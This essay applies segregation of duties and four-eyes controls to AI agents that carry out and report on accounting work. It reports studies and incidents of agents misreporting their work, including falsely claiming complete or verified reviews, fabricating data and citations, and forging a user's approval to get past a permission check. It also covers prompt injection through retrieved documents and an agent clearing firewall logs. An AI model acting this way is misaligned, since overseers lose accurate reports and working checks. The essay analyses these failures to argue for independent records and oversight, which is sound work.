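# Segregation of duties and the four-eyes principle when AI agents perform and report work

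## How organisations divide work so that nobody can both act and conceal

Segregation of duties means having different people authorise, execute, record and check a transaction, so that no one can both do something wrong and hide it. It is one part of internal control, the accountants' term for the procedures an organisation uses to guard its assets and keep its records accurate. The four-eyes principle is a related rule under which a sensitive action takes effect only after a second person has approved it. Companies, banks, charities and public bodies use both, some because laws or professional standards require it and others because they adopted them after a theft.

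Many organisations now give parts of this work to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in several steps by using tools such as files, payment systems or code repositories. An agent handling a supplier's invoice may look up the order, enter the bill, prepare the payment and then report the result to the person who assigned the task. An accounts department would divide these steps among several people, and what changes when one system does them all depends on why they were divided.

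### The four duties

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal agencies for Congress, sets the rules for those agencies in *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025). GAO says managers should separate authorising transactions, processing and recording them, reviewing them, and handling any related assets. In *Segregation of Duties* (2019), a handbook for small local governments, the Washington State Auditor's Office lists the duties as custody, recording, reconciliation and authorisation. The two lists differ on where processing belongs, but the difference matters little.

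Authorising means deciding that a transaction may happen. Executing means carrying it out, or holding the asset while it happens, such as by placing the order, keeping the stock or releasing the money. Recording means writing the event into the books. Checking means comparing the books with something outside them, such as a count of the shelves or a bank statement. Accountants use the term reconciliation for comparing two records of the same events that different people made separately.

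The Washington handbook illustrates the division with four employees. Robert takes customers' cash to the bank, and Michael confirms that each day's deposit arrived in full and on time. Angela keeps the accounting records, and Beth signs cheques and authorises transfers. Robert could pocket a payment, but he cannot alter the ledger to hide the shortfall, and Michael checks the deposits for missing money. Angela also reconciles the bank account, though a stricter scheme would separate recording from checking. She has little to gain from a false entry because she never handles cash and cannot sign cheques.

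The four duties form six pairs, and someone who holds both duties in a pair could commit a particular kind of wrongdoing. Most of the examples below come from the Washington handbook's tables of conflicting jobs. The payroll example comes from *Segregation of duties*, a guidance page by New Zealand's Serious Fraud Office.

| Duties in one person's hands | What can then go wrong |
|---|---|
| Authorising and executing | The person approves equipment nobody needs and takes it home, or approves and sends a payment nobody else wanted |
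| Authorising and recording | The person enters an adjustment in the books and approves it alone, so a mistaken entry meets no second reader |
| Authorising and checking | The person signs money out of the bank account and then passes the bank statement as correct |
| Executing and recording | The person keeps a customer's payment and writes off the debt, or removes stock and lowers the stock figure |
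| Executing and checking | The person steals from the storeroom and then reports a full count |
| Recording and checking | The person enters the payroll and verifies the calculation, so one misunderstanding passes twice |

Someone with custody of assets alone can still steal them, but the books will continue to show what should be there. A thief who also has access to the books can hide the loss. Fraud data are at least consistent with this. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases of fraud by people against the organisations they worked for. Accounting and operations staff each accounted for 13% of the cases. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, attributes their prominence to broad access to both assets and financial records.

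### Splitting a process and doubling a decision

Segregation of duties divides a process among different people. The four-eyes principle leaves the process as it is but requires two people for a single decision within it. Banks call these two people the maker and the checker. The maker enters a transfer, which waits until the checker releases it. A cheque that needs two signatures is a paper example of the same principle. GAO lists segregation of duties separately from approval by several levels or units, which it treats as a form of authorisation for riskier transactions.

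The people in a four-eyes check usually look at the same documents. For example, a finance manager and a director might both sign a $48,000 payment after reading the same invoice, without either of them going to the warehouse. Segregation of duties brings in people with different information, such as a clerk who has counted the boxes. An organisation can therefore separate duties well with one signature on each payment, or poorly with several.

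The two also tend to work at different times. A second approval is what GAO calls a preventive control, because it stops an action before it happens, while a bank reconciliation is a detective control that finds the problem afterwards. GAO tells managers to consider preventive controls first because they are generally more cost-effective. But a rule requiring a second approval has to be enforced. The Washington State Auditor's Office suggests requiring two signatures on cheques when the same employee processes and authorises payments, but warns that some banks will not check for the second signature.

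### An invoice for 400 units

A company orders 400 units of a part at $120 each, for a total of $48,000. The supplier delivers 340 and bills for 400. Suppose people do all the work.

A department manager approves the purchase, and a purchasing officer sends the supplier a purchase order for 400 units. When the goods arrive, a receiving clerk in the warehouse counts them and records 340. The supplier's invoice goes to another office, where an accounts payable clerk, who handles suppliers' bills, compares it with the order and the receiving clerk's count. Accountants call this comparison a three-way match.

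| Document | Who wrote it | Units | Value at $120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase order | Purchasing officer | 400 | $48,000 |
| Goods count | Receiving clerk | 340 | $40,800 |
| Invoice | Supplier | 400 | $48,000 |

The order and the invoice both show $48,000. A clerk who compared only those two would pass the bill, and the company would pay $48,000 for $40,800 worth of goods. But the count shows that 60 units are missing, worth $7,200 at $120 each. The clerk therefore stops the invoice and asks the supplier to send the missing units or correct the bill, and the supplier corrects it. The clerk enters $40,800 in the books, and a finance manager who has handled neither the order nor the goods approves and releases the payment. At the end of the month, an accountant who had no part in the purchase compares the company's ledger with the bank statement and finds a payment of $40,800 in each.

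That last step, bank reconciliation, would not have saved the $7,200. If the clerk had entered $48,000 and the manager had paid $48,000, the ledger and the bank statement would have matched. Reconciliation can catch other problems, such as a payment that left the bank but was never entered in the books, or a cheque that somebody altered after the manager signed it. Comparing two records can reveal a wrong only if the wrong makes them differ. A short delivery makes the invoice differ from the count of goods received, so detecting it depends on the count.

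Someone with no reason to prefer one answer to another has to actually count the delivery. In one of the Serious Fraud Office's examples, employees who order assets from suppliers cannot confirm the delivery in the accounting system. A purchasing officer who could do both could take 60 units home and enter 400. An honest one might also enter 400 without counting, because that is how many should have come.

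A separate counter may still copy the expected number instead of counting. In *Financial Management*, an audit of military depots, GAO described staff who looked up the expected quantity in the inventory system before and during their counts, although their instructions forbade it. A $1.3 million discrepancy would have gone unnoticed if the auditors had not insisted on a physical count. A later GAO guide to stock counts lists blind counts, in which the counter does not know the expected number, as one of its key factors. For the 400 units, the receiving clerk's copy of the order should therefore name the part but omit the quantity.

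An accounts payable clerk who could also edit suppliers' bank details could pay the right amount into the wrong account, and the three-way match would not detect it. The Washington handbook therefore assigns maintenance of the supplier list to someone else.

### Why it works: accomplices and missed errors

Dividing the work means that an employee needs an accomplice to commit fraud. Suppose that the accounts payable clerk wants to pass the bill for 400 units and split the extra $7,200 with the supplier. The receiving clerk's count would not match the bill, so the plan fails unless the receiving clerk joins in. A colleague who is asked to join may refuse and tell the manager, and one who agrees will want a share and may talk later. GAO notes that separating duties reduces the risk that managers will override controls but cannot rule it out, because two or more employees can act together.

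People collude in fraud fairly often. In ACFE's cases, one person acting alone committed 51% of the frauds, with a median loss of $55,000. Pairs committed 18%, with a median of $125,000, and groups of three or more committed 31%, with a median of $324,000. ACFE thinks the losses are larger probably partly because groups are better able to get past controls. Other employees made up 48% of the accomplices and vendors 29%. A colluding vendor might, for example, bill for goods that never came.

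These figures only partly support the collusion argument. If nearly half of known frauds involve two or more people, needing a partner does not stop everyone. But nobody can count the people who gave up because they had no partner, since frauds that never happened leave no record. Larger organisations may also have both more separation of duties and more to steal, which would raise losses from collusion whether or not the controls worked. At most, the pattern is consistent with separated duties deterring some lone thieves but not better organised ones.

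Having a second person check the work also protects against honest mistakes, because an error goes uncorrected only if one person makes it and another misses it. If the two failures are independent, the probability of this is *e* × *m*, where *e* is the probability that the person doing the work makes an error on a given invoice and *m* is the share of errors that the checker misses. If both are 10%, then out of 1,000 invoices, 100 contain an error, the checker catches 90 of those, and 10 go out wrong, which is 1% of the total. ISCA's *SSA 315 (Revised August 2021)* (2021), a Singapore auditing standard, similarly describes audit risk as a function of the risk of misstatement and the risk of failing to detect it.

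The 10% figures are round numbers for illustration, and real approvers often miss far more. The larger assumption is independence, meaning that the cause of the first person's error doesn't affect whether the checker notices it. If a receiving clerk copies the expected quantity from a screen for half of all deliveries and counts the other half with a 10% miss rate, the copied figures catch no short deliveries. The clerk's overall miss rate is then 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 10% = 55%, and with *e* still at 10% the product rises from 1% to 5.5%. A clerk who always copies has a miss rate of 100%. One invoice in ten then goes out wrong with two people's initials on it, the same error rate as with no checker.

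The product also doesn't apply to theft. Errors aren't placed deliberately, but a thief who knows what the checker looks at will put the false figure somewhere else.

### Rita Crundwell and the city of Dixon

Rita Crundwell stole $53.7 million from Dixon, Illinois, a city of about 15,700 people, while she was its comptroller and treasurer. From her appointment in 1983 until her arrest in April 2012, she "handled all of the city's finances", according to the US Attorney's Office in *Former Dixon Comptroller Rita Crundwell Pleads Guilty to Federal Fraud Charge* (2012).

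On 18 December 1990 Crundwell opened a bank account in the city's name that she alone controlled. It was titled RSCDA, for Reserve Sewer Capital Development Account, which was not a real city account. She moved money from other city accounts into the city's genuine Capital Development Fund, and from there into her secret account. *Former Dixon Comptroller Rita Crundwell Sentenced To Nearly 20 Years*, from the US Attorney's Office, describes her transactions on 8 September 2009. She wrote cheques for $150,000 and $200,000 on two city accounts and paid both into the Capital Development Fund. She then wrote a cheque for $350,000 to "Treasurer", paid it into the secret account, and created an invoice from the State of Illinois for a sewer project to explain the payment. Later that day she moved $225,000 from the secret account to her horse business to pay for a quarter horse named Pizzazzy Lady.

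The city's comptroller had ended up with all four duties. She could move the city's money without anyone else's approval, and she alone controlled the account that received it. She supplied the paperwork, including 159 false invoices. She also controlled the checking, because she collected the city's mail, including its bank statements. When she was away, she had a relative or a colleague set her mail aside. At budget meetings, she blamed the missing money on the economy and late payments from the state.

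Dixon had auditors, but Crundwell had created the invoices they saw for these transfers. The bank sent accurate statements for the secret account only to her.

Discovering the thefts took no special skill. In 2011 Crundwell took 12 weeks of unpaid leave on top of her four weeks of paid holiday. The employee who stood in for her asked for all of the city's bank statements, found the RSCDA account, and took the records to the mayor, who had not known the account existed. The mayor went to law enforcement that autumn. By then the thefts had gone on for more than 20 years, growing from $181,000 in 1991 to a peak of $5.8 million in 2008. Crundwell's salary near the end was $80,000. A federal judge sentenced her to 19 years and 7 months.

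A second signature might not have stopped her. A colleague countersigning the $350,000 cheque could have asked for supporting documents and received an invoice for a sewer project, an ordinary city expense. But a colleague who opened the mail from the bank would have found an account nobody else had heard of. AGA (2026), an association of US government accountants, still uses the Dixon case in its training slides. The slides also cite a study of public-sector fraud that ranked a lack of management or independent reviews among the top three weaknesses.

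### Offices too small to divide

Many public bodies and firms are smaller than Dixon. A town with one bookkeeper cannot give four duties to four people. It can instead add compensating controls, the accountants' term for checks that make up for duties an organisation cannot fully separate, such as a supervisor's review of a sample. GAO expects managers to design such controls wherever limited staff makes separation impractical.

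The Washington State Auditor's Office describes one way to divide the work between a single clerk and an overseer. The clerk enters invoices and prepares cheques. The overseer reads the supporting documents, approves the invoices, and signs and posts the cheques. The clerk can even prepare the bank reconciliation, provided that the overseer reviews it and either sees the account online or receives the original statement by post. The overseer can come from outside the staff, and may be an elected official, an outside accountant or a neighbouring government that receives the same service in return. With a second clerk, one can process invoices while the other keeps the list of suppliers, and the overseer still authorises payment.

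Other measures in the handbook cost very little. Managers can count cash or stock without warning, or have employees swap tasks from time to time. They can also require finance staff to take their annual leave and have a colleague do all their work while they are away. In Dixon, such a rule could have exposed the secret account in its first year if the stand-in had opened the mail. The handbook also warns that a division of duties on paper may achieve nothing if the software doesn't enforce it. Offices often give an employee full access in case a colleague falls ill, or forget to withdraw old permissions when someone changes jobs.

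Compensating controls are mostly weaker than the separation of duties they replace. Suppose an owner reviews a random sample of one invoice in ten and catches 90% of the errors in it. The owner then catches only 9% of the errors across all invoices. If one invoice in ten contains an error, about 9.1% of all invoices go out wrong, compared with 1% when a checker who also catches 90% of errors reads every invoice.

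Repeated theft is easier to catch by sampling. A bookkeeper who pads one invoice a month, and cannot predict which invoices the owner will check, has a 91% chance of escaping detection each time. The chance of escaping it for 24 months in a row is 0.91 to the power of 24, or about 10%. Sampling is therefore a reasonable defence against slow theft of the kind Dixon suffered, but a poor one against a single large transfer. The Washington handbook recommends a second authorisation for every electronic payment above a set amount.

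## What is lost when one agent does the work and writes the only account of it

Suppose the company from the invoice example hands the same purchase to an AI agent. The department manager asks for 400 units at $120 each and leaves the rest to the agent, which sends the order to the supplier. The supplier delivers 340 units with a delivery note that lists 400. Warehouse staff scan the note and shelve the boxes without counting the units. The agent relies on the scan and records 400 units as received. When the invoice arrives, the agent compares it with the order and the receipt entry, finds no difference, enters the bill in the ledger and pays $48,000. It then reports to the manager that the order, receipt and invoice match and that it has paid the supplier in full.

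The company has overpaid by $7,200, and nothing in its files shows it.

| Document | Who wrote it | Source of the quantity | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase order | Agent | Manager's request | 400 |
| Delivery note | Supplier | Supplier's own paperwork | 400 |
| Receipt entry | Agent | Delivery note | 400 |
| Invoice | Supplier | Supplier's own paperwork | 400 |
| Ledger entry | Agent | Invoice | 400 |
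| Report to the manager | Agent | The records above | 400 |

When people did the work, the receiving clerk's figure of 340 came from counting the delivery. The agent's receipt entry repeats the supplier's figure, so the three-way match now compares the supplier's delivery note with the supplier's invoice. The agent would still catch a supplier who printed 340 on the note and billed for 400, but not one whose note and invoice give the same wrong figure.

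The manager has little chance of finding the error from a desk. Anyone who relies on the report will miss it, however carefully they read, because the report shows a match. The files behind it also match, because the agent filled in the company's side from the supplier's side. If the manager asks the agent to check again, it will read the same scan. Dixon's auditors had a similar problem when they examined sewer invoices that Rita Crundwell had written herself. The only evidence against the $48,000 is the stock in the warehouse, which becomes weaker evidence as people take parts from the boxes. After a few weeks, nobody can show whether the supplier sent only 340 units or the company lost 60 after delivery.

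A lone bookkeeper who does the work and keeps the only record of it creates the same weakness as an agent that does both. An agent can introduce this weakness even at companies with enough staff to divide the duties, and it can repeat one mistake many times. A tired clerk skips the count on some deliveries, but an agent that treats a delivery note as proof that the goods arrived may do so for every delivery.

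### False claims, misunderstandings and omissions

The agent's report on the 400 units could mislead the manager in three different ways.

The agent might make a false claim about its own work, such as writing "warehouse count confirmed: 400" when it had neither seen a count nor asked anyone for one. *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026), a paper on AI agents in the earth sciences, records several similar fabrications. After a failed download, agents generated random numbers and stored them in variables named as if they held a scientific model's output. In one literature review, 7 of the 21 references an agent cited had never appeared in any search result it had seen.

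Or the agent might write "400 units received" because it mistook the delivery note for a record of what arrived. The report then matches what the agent believes, but the belief is wrong. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a software developer whose database was missing tables. The agent added code to create them and reported that the tables would now exist. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors. The new code discarded every instruction it should have run, because each block began with a comment. The agent had made the change but had not noticed that it had no effect.

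A misleading document can have the same effect. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) tested agents on web tasks while deliberately interfering with the environment. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, asked to return an Amazon purchase, submitted the request and received a forged success message. It relied on this message and declared the task finished without checking the order's status.

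The agent might write "the invoice agrees with the purchase order and the supplier's delivery note; paid $48,000". This is true, but it omits that nobody counted the boxes, and a busy manager could easily take it to mean that somebody had.

Only the false claim involves anything like dishonesty. An agent that invents a count has evidence against its claim in its own transcript, the running record of its actions and their results, which contains no count. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) calls this overclaiming, which it defines as a statement about work done that evidence in the agent's own context contradicts. The definition leaves out intent, so it applies whether or not an AI system can intend to deceive. An agent that misreads a delivery note has no such evidence against its claim, and one that doesn't mention that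 the count is missing has asserted nothing untrue. A person can deceive by leaving things out, but the same gap appears when the writer never considered that a count was necessary.

The distinction matters for choosing a remedy. Better training in honesty could prevent the invented count and still leave the company paying for 60 missing units, because a sincere agent can misread a document. Questioning the agent has similar limits. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes tests in which models that had come across leaked answers usually admitted it when testers asked directly. But an agent that has misunderstood the delivery note can't admit a mistake it doesn't know about. It will disclose an omission only if the manager asks the right question, and a manager who thinks to ask who counted the boxes has already found the weak point in the account.

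The receiving clerk's count reveals the error in all three cases. The clerk counted 340 and the agent reported 400, so the company can hold the payment before anyone has worked out why the agent was wrong.

### How often the reports are wrong

Smyth and colleagues tested whether agents would disclose that they had left work unfinished. They gave 12 models five review tasks, such as auditing a billing service's code for security flaws or turning a software team's backlog into a plan. Each task came with a set of files small enough for every model to read at once, and the instructions asked the agent to explain how it had scoped its review. They compared the agent's final response with the transcript, counting a file as read if even one line unique to it had reached the agent.

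By that lenient measure, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. The agent explicitly claimed a complete review in 52.8% of those incomplete runs, didn't mention the gap in 27.5%, and admitted that the review was partial in only 19.6%. These proportions differed greatly by model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed a full review in 59% of its incomplete runs and admitted the gap in the rest. xAI's Grok 4.6 made that false claim in 9.8% of its incomplete runs and didn't mention the gap in 65.9%.

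The files also contained planted defects. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted to a partial review missed even more, 76.8%, but their reports were safer to rely on than the false ones because the reader knew the review still had to be finished.

These rates come from tasks that Smyth and colleagues designed to be demanding, partly because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. They warn against applying the figures to agents' work in general. Yang and colleagues studied ordinary use, sampling 435 work reports from real programming sessions and checking each against the record of what the agent had done before writing it. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37.2%). The sessions came from developers who had chosen to publish their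 logs, so they may not represent programmers in companies.

Yang and colleagues also examined a separate set of 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. Only 3.8% were outright errors about whether or when the agent had done something, or what an action had changed. In 69.3%, the agent had overstated what its work achieved, often after making real changes and passing real tests. One agent reported that a repair was "deployed and healthy" when the health check it relied on was for the previous version of the software. These proportions cover only errors that users noticed, so they may understate the kinds that are hard to spot. Still, they suggest that a manager should worry more about agents overstating what real work achieved than about agents inventing work.

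Developers of AI systems have published much lower figures. Anthropic examined 886 everyday uses of a nearly finished version of Claude Mythos 5 by its own staff. In 16 of them, or 1.8%, the model reported work as done or verified when it wasn't. In 41 it stated an unverified guess as fact, and in 3 it invented important details. Anthropic used Claude to identify the problems and describes the counts as a rough guide to frequency.

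Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives an even lower figure. An automated classifier searched training episodes for final reports that contradicted what the model had done. On tasks that allow comparison between models, it flagged 0.18% of episodes for Mythos 5.1, against 0.59% for Claude Opus 4.6, the oldest model in the comparison. This looks like progress, but the classifier flags only clear-cut contradictions. The same document notes that in everyday use Mythos 5.1 often exaggerates how complete its work is and fails to verify important claims.

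| Source | What the researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Incomplete reviews that the agent called complete | 52.8% |
| Smyth and colleagues | Incomplete reviews in which the agent did not mention the gap | 27.5% |
| Yang and colleagues | Work reports with at least one false or unsupported claim | 37.2% |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Everyday uses in which the agent reported unfinished or unverified work as done or verified | 1.8% |
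| Anthropic, September 2026 | Training episodes with a report that clearly contradicted the work | 0.18% |

Much of the spread comes from different denominators. Anthropic divided by all uses or all training episodes, including those where the agent had no failure to hide. Smyth and colleagues' 52.8% covers only runs in which the agent had left something undone. Of all their runs, 35.9% included a false claim of completeness.

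The narrower denominator is more useful to a manager deciding whether to rely on a report. Reading the report is a form of checking, and its miss rate is the share of failures that the report doesn't reveal. In Smyth and colleagues' tests, this rate was 80.4%, counting both false claims and omissions. In the earlier illustration, where one invoice in ten contains an error, relying on reports with this miss rate would let about 8% of all invoices go out wrong, compared with 1% with an independent checker. The miss rate can be close to 100% when the agent has misunderstood something, because it doesn't know that there is anything to reveal.

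Other tests suggest that the miss rate depends heavily on the task and the agent. *CodeActionBench* (2026) had agents write programs to control robots, then asked them whether each attempt had succeeded. A separate verifier, whose verdict the agents could not see, judged the results. One set-up falsely claimed success in 3 of its 20 failed attempts, and two others did so in 13 of 38 and 11 of 41. In the altered web tasks, four of the six agents that worked from a text version of the page declared completion in at least 99% of runs, so the claim gave users almost no information about whether the task had succeeded. Between 54% and 85% of those runs had failed.

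None of this evidence comes from accounts departments, and in one respect programming makes self-reporting look safer than it is. Faulty code often breaks when somebody runs it, as the developer with the missing tables found within minutes. But a bank processes an overpayment like any other transfer, and the supplier has no reason to complain about receiving $48,000.

### A release that looked healthy

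One incident at Anthropic shows how a report can go wrong during serious work. An employee had just launched a software change and asked Claude to monitor it. After about six minutes, Claude reported that the release looked healthy, with no movement in errors. An hour later, it still saw no reason to switch the change off.

While Claude was searching for one type of error, about 77,000 errors of another type built up under different names. After the problem became clear, Claude investigated and estimated that between 37,000 and 54,000 requests were affected, when the true figure was around a million. It also blamed the release for an alert that had fired three and a half minutes before the change went live. Another AI agent working under Claude had supplied that detail, and Claude had passed it on without comparing the times. When the employee questioned the claim, Claude acknowledged that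 this was the third time in the review that the employee's doubts had exposed a real mistake.

Whether the first report was fabrication is debatable. Anthropic labels the incident both as a failure to do an easy check and as fabrication, its term for inventing details that the model never observed. But the search had apparently returned zero for the one error it covered, so the health report may have been closer to a misunderstanding, in which Claude took the absence of one error for the absence of all errors. Either way, the report would have misled an employee who relied on it.

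The evidence is also limited because Anthropic chose and edited the excerpts, and much of the explanation for what went wrong comes from Claude's later statements, which are self-reports too. These limits are hard to avoid in this subject. The later statements are more believable than the original health report because they contradict the model's earlier claims and refer to error counts and timestamps that insiders could check, though outsiders cannot.

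In a second, simpler incident from the same document, an employee asked Claude to rebuild a revenue report, a task close to the work of an accounts department. Claude edited the workflow, ran several checks on its structure and permissions, and described the result as "verified end-to-end". It had never run the workflow, although it was supposed to. The mistake did little harm only because the employee ran the workflow at once and got an error message. If the workflow had run without an error but left out some of the revenue, the employee would have had to notice that the total was wrong to catch the mistake.

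### The objection that an agent has nothing to gain

A clerk might want the extra $7,200, but an agent has no debts or personal expenses, so dividing its duties may seem unnecessary as a precaution against theft.

The objection is partly right. An agent has no use for 60 units of stock or a customer's payment, so some of the classic conflicts between duties matter less when an agent holds both, at least as long as nobody directs it to steal. A company might reasonably put less effort into guarding the stockroom against its agent than against an employee.

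But dividing the work also protects against mistakes. The delivery could have been short because the supplier miscounted, and gone unnoticed because the warehouse staff were busy or the agent misread a document. The company would still lose the same $7,200. Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *Task-State Governance* about agents that operate ordinary computer applications. They argue that users cannot verify what changed when the agent's report is the only evidence, so the agent that did the work should never certify that it is complete.

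Agents may also have something like a motive, though not a financial one. Developers train models partly by rewarding successful results, and a grader that sees only a summary may reward a convincing one. Smyth and colleagues suggest that this could teach models to appear finished, especially on long or tedious tasks where doing the work takes far more effort than claiming to have done it. They did not test the idea. They note that OpenAI blamed false claims by its o3 model on graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts, and that OpenAI reported reducing the problem by rewarding honest admissions of failure. OpenAI's later GPT-5.6 models still claimed a complete review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs.

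Pressure to finish can lead an agent to falsify an approval. Anthropic's September document describes a case in which a safety check required the user's explicit permission before Claude Fable 5.1 could delete a job to free computing power for an experiment. The model satisfied the check by inventing a quotation from the user. Anthropic found such workarounds in fewer than 0.01% of the model outputs it monitored, and saw no sign that the model was pursuing goals of its own. Still, an auditor who found the invented quotation would treat it as a forged approval, whatever the reason for it.

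People who work with the agent may have ordinary motives for fraud. Suppose the department manager wants to pay a friend's company for 400 units that never existed. When people do the work, the manager has to fool the receiving clerk, the accounts payable clerk and the finance manager, or recruit them and perhaps share the money. With the agent, the manager can write that the goods came straight to the department and ask it to record 400 units and pay, without offering it a share. Because the agent cannot see the department, it may produce a receipt entry, a ledger entry and a payment that all agree.

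An agent might refuse, or ask for proof of delivery, but a company cannot count on it. Anthropic tested each of its models in about 4,100 simulated sessions, in which another AI system tried to draw out bad behaviour. Claude Mythos 5.1 went along with human misuse slightly more than Claude Opus 5 did, and more readily accepted claims of authorisation it could not verify. The scores are useful mainly for comparing models, so they don't show how often an agent would pay a false bill. The manager's request might not even look like misuse, since departments sometimes receive goods directly.

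Outsiders can try the same thing. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, notes that anyone who can influence an agent's inputs may be able to steer it, for example by hiding instructions in a document it retrieves. An accounts payable agent receives documents from suppliers every day. Dykstra adds that a colleague who signs off on a change can face questions and sanctions, but nobody is responsible for an agent's approval unless the organisation assigns that responsibility. Colleagues also tend to signal when they are unsure, whereas current AI systems, in Dykstra's account, sound much the same whether or not they have good grounds for what they write. A manager who reads "400 units received" therefore cannot tell from the tone that nobody opened a box.

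## Keeping the record out of the agent's hands

The manager could rely on "400 units received" if someone other than the agent had recorded the figure. A company can take the recording duty back from the agent by using independent records of the work, made by systems the agent cannot write to or people it cannot instruct. These records come from the systems the agent uses, from outsiders such as the bank, and from people who enter what they have seen.

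The agent's own log does not qualify as an independent record. An agent runs inside a program called a harness, which passes messages between the AI model and its tools and records what happened. In *Hearsay* (2026), Dai, Yang and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found that only the harness wrote the record in each one. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents keep a simple log file that a malicious tool can overwrite.

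Sealing a log does not stop the system that writes it from falsifying it. A common seal is a hash chain, in which each entry contains a code computed from the entry before it, so a later edit breaks the chain. Dai and colleagues made one harness falsify its log while it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had not written. All 28 logs passed the hash-chain check, because nobody had changed them after the harness wrote them.

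Logs can also lose material without any sabotage. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, sometimes rejected a model's reply, for instance because it contained several tool calls, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. This happened in 19 of 28 runs in one set, and the logs showed no sign of a gap.

### Logs from the systems the agent uses

When the agent pays the supplier, the payment system writes an entry with the amount, the destination account, the time and the login. The agent causes this entry but has no need to edit or delete it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which cyber security agencies from four other countries co-wrote, recommends giving agents no write access to logs and holding any request to delete a log until a person approves it. In one of its scenarios, an organisation gives an agent that installs updates broad write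 access to its files. An insider asks the agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both.

The payment system's administrators can often alter its log, so the log is independent of the agent but not of them. This matters when the company decides who should own the log.

Where a tool keeps no log, the company can add one. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes wrappers around an agent's tools that save every request and response, and a trap that saves every typed command before it runs. The logs go to a directory that the agent can read but not modify. A script then compares the logs with the agent's own record. An entry that appears in only one may indicate a hidden or invented action.

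Such logs can catch an agent giving a false account of what it did. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) tested agents in workspaces where a planted file took the place of a genuine software component. Of 13 final reports that mentioned the security problem, 3 denied that the planted code had run, although independent logs showed that it had run 2, 6 and 19 times in those cases. Inspecting the files afterwards was not enough to establish whether the code had run, because agents sometimes deleted or overwrote the traces.

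A payment log proves that the company sent $48,000 to a particular account. If the entry also contains the words "400 units received", that doesn't prove the units arrived, because the agent typed those words into the description field. A tool accurately logs whatever input the agent gives it, whether or not the input is true. Anyone using the log therefore needs to know which fields the agent filled in.

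An agent can also filter a tool's output. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that reduced the output of a code-checking program to a single line, which gave the number of files checked and the time taken. That line is genuine, but it doesn't show whether the program found any faults.

### Records that outsiders hold

The bank writes its own record of the payment, which neither the agent nor the company can change. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of US listed companies. Its standard on audit evidence, *AS 1105*, treats evidence from a knowledgeable independent source as generally more reliable than evidence from inside the company alone. It also treats evidence that auditors obtain directly as generally more reliable than evidence they obtain indirectly.

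An outsider's document may pass through the agent on its way to the reader. In Dixon, the bank's statements were accurate, but Rita Crundwell collected them from the post. An agent that downloads the bank statement and saves it in the accounts folder is in a similar position. For financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, when a company gives its auditors electronic information from outside, AS 1105 requires them to test whether the company modified it or to test the company's controls over it (PCAOB, 2025). An accounts department can easily get the same protection by having an accountant, rather than the agent, log in to the bank's website.

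A supplier's statement of account lists its bills and the payments it has received. If the agent had sent the $48,000 to the wrong bank account, the company's log would show a payment but the supplier's statement would show an unpaid invoice. The statement would not reveal the missing 60 units, because the supplier either believes it sent 400 or wants the company to believe it did. Outside parties can be independent of the agent and still have an interest in what their records show.

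Companies that provide AI models can also act as outside record-keepers. Dai and colleagues retrieved one provider's stored copies of 708 model calls, and all of them matched the researchers' own log. An operator that rewrote its own log could not change the provider's copy.

### What people count and enter

In the invoice example, only the goods count shows how many units arrived. The receiving clerk counts 340 and enters the figure in the warehouse system under a personal login. The agent needs to read that entry but should not be able to create or change one. If the clerk later finds a mistake, they should add a correcting entry without erasing the first, so that both figures and both times stay visible.

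The agent should not be able to influence what the clerk records either. If it asks the warehouse to confirm that 400 units arrived, a busy clerk may say yes without counting, and the agent's figure is then recorded under the clerk's name. A blind count, in which the clerk counts without being shown the expected quantity, prevents this only if the agent's messages leave out the quantity too.

Even a careful count proves only what was on the loading dock at the time. It doesn't show whether the parts work or whether someone removed a box the next day.

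| Record | Who writes it | Who could alter or delete it | What it can prove | What it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own log | The harness | The harness, and sometimes a tool | What the harness chose to save | That the log is true or complete |
| Payment log | The payment system | The system's administrators | The company sent $48,000, when, and under which login | That the company owed $48,000 |
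| Bank statement | The bank | Only the bank, if the statement comes directly | $48,000 left the account | That any goods arrived |
| Supplier's statement | The supplier | The supplier | What the supplier says it billed and received | What it delivered |
| Goods count | The receiving clerk | The clerk and the warehouse system's administrators | The clerk recorded 340 units that day | That the clerk counted correctly, or what happened to the units later |

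### Comparing claims with records

The company can then reconcile the agent's report with these records. Suppose the agent again relies on the delivery note and pays in full, but this time a clerk has counted the boxes. An accountant lists the agent's claims and looks for an independent record of each, then searches the records for events the agent did not report.

| Agent's claim | Independent record | Result |
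|---|---|---|
| Ordered 400 units | Supplier's order confirmation, sent directly to purchasing: 400 units | Match |
| Received 400 units | Goods count: 340 units | Mismatch |
| Emailed the supplier to confirm its bank details | Mail server log: no such email | Claim without a record |
| Paid $48,000 | Bank statement: $48,000 | Match |
| None | Payment log: $900 to a haulage firm | Record without a claim |

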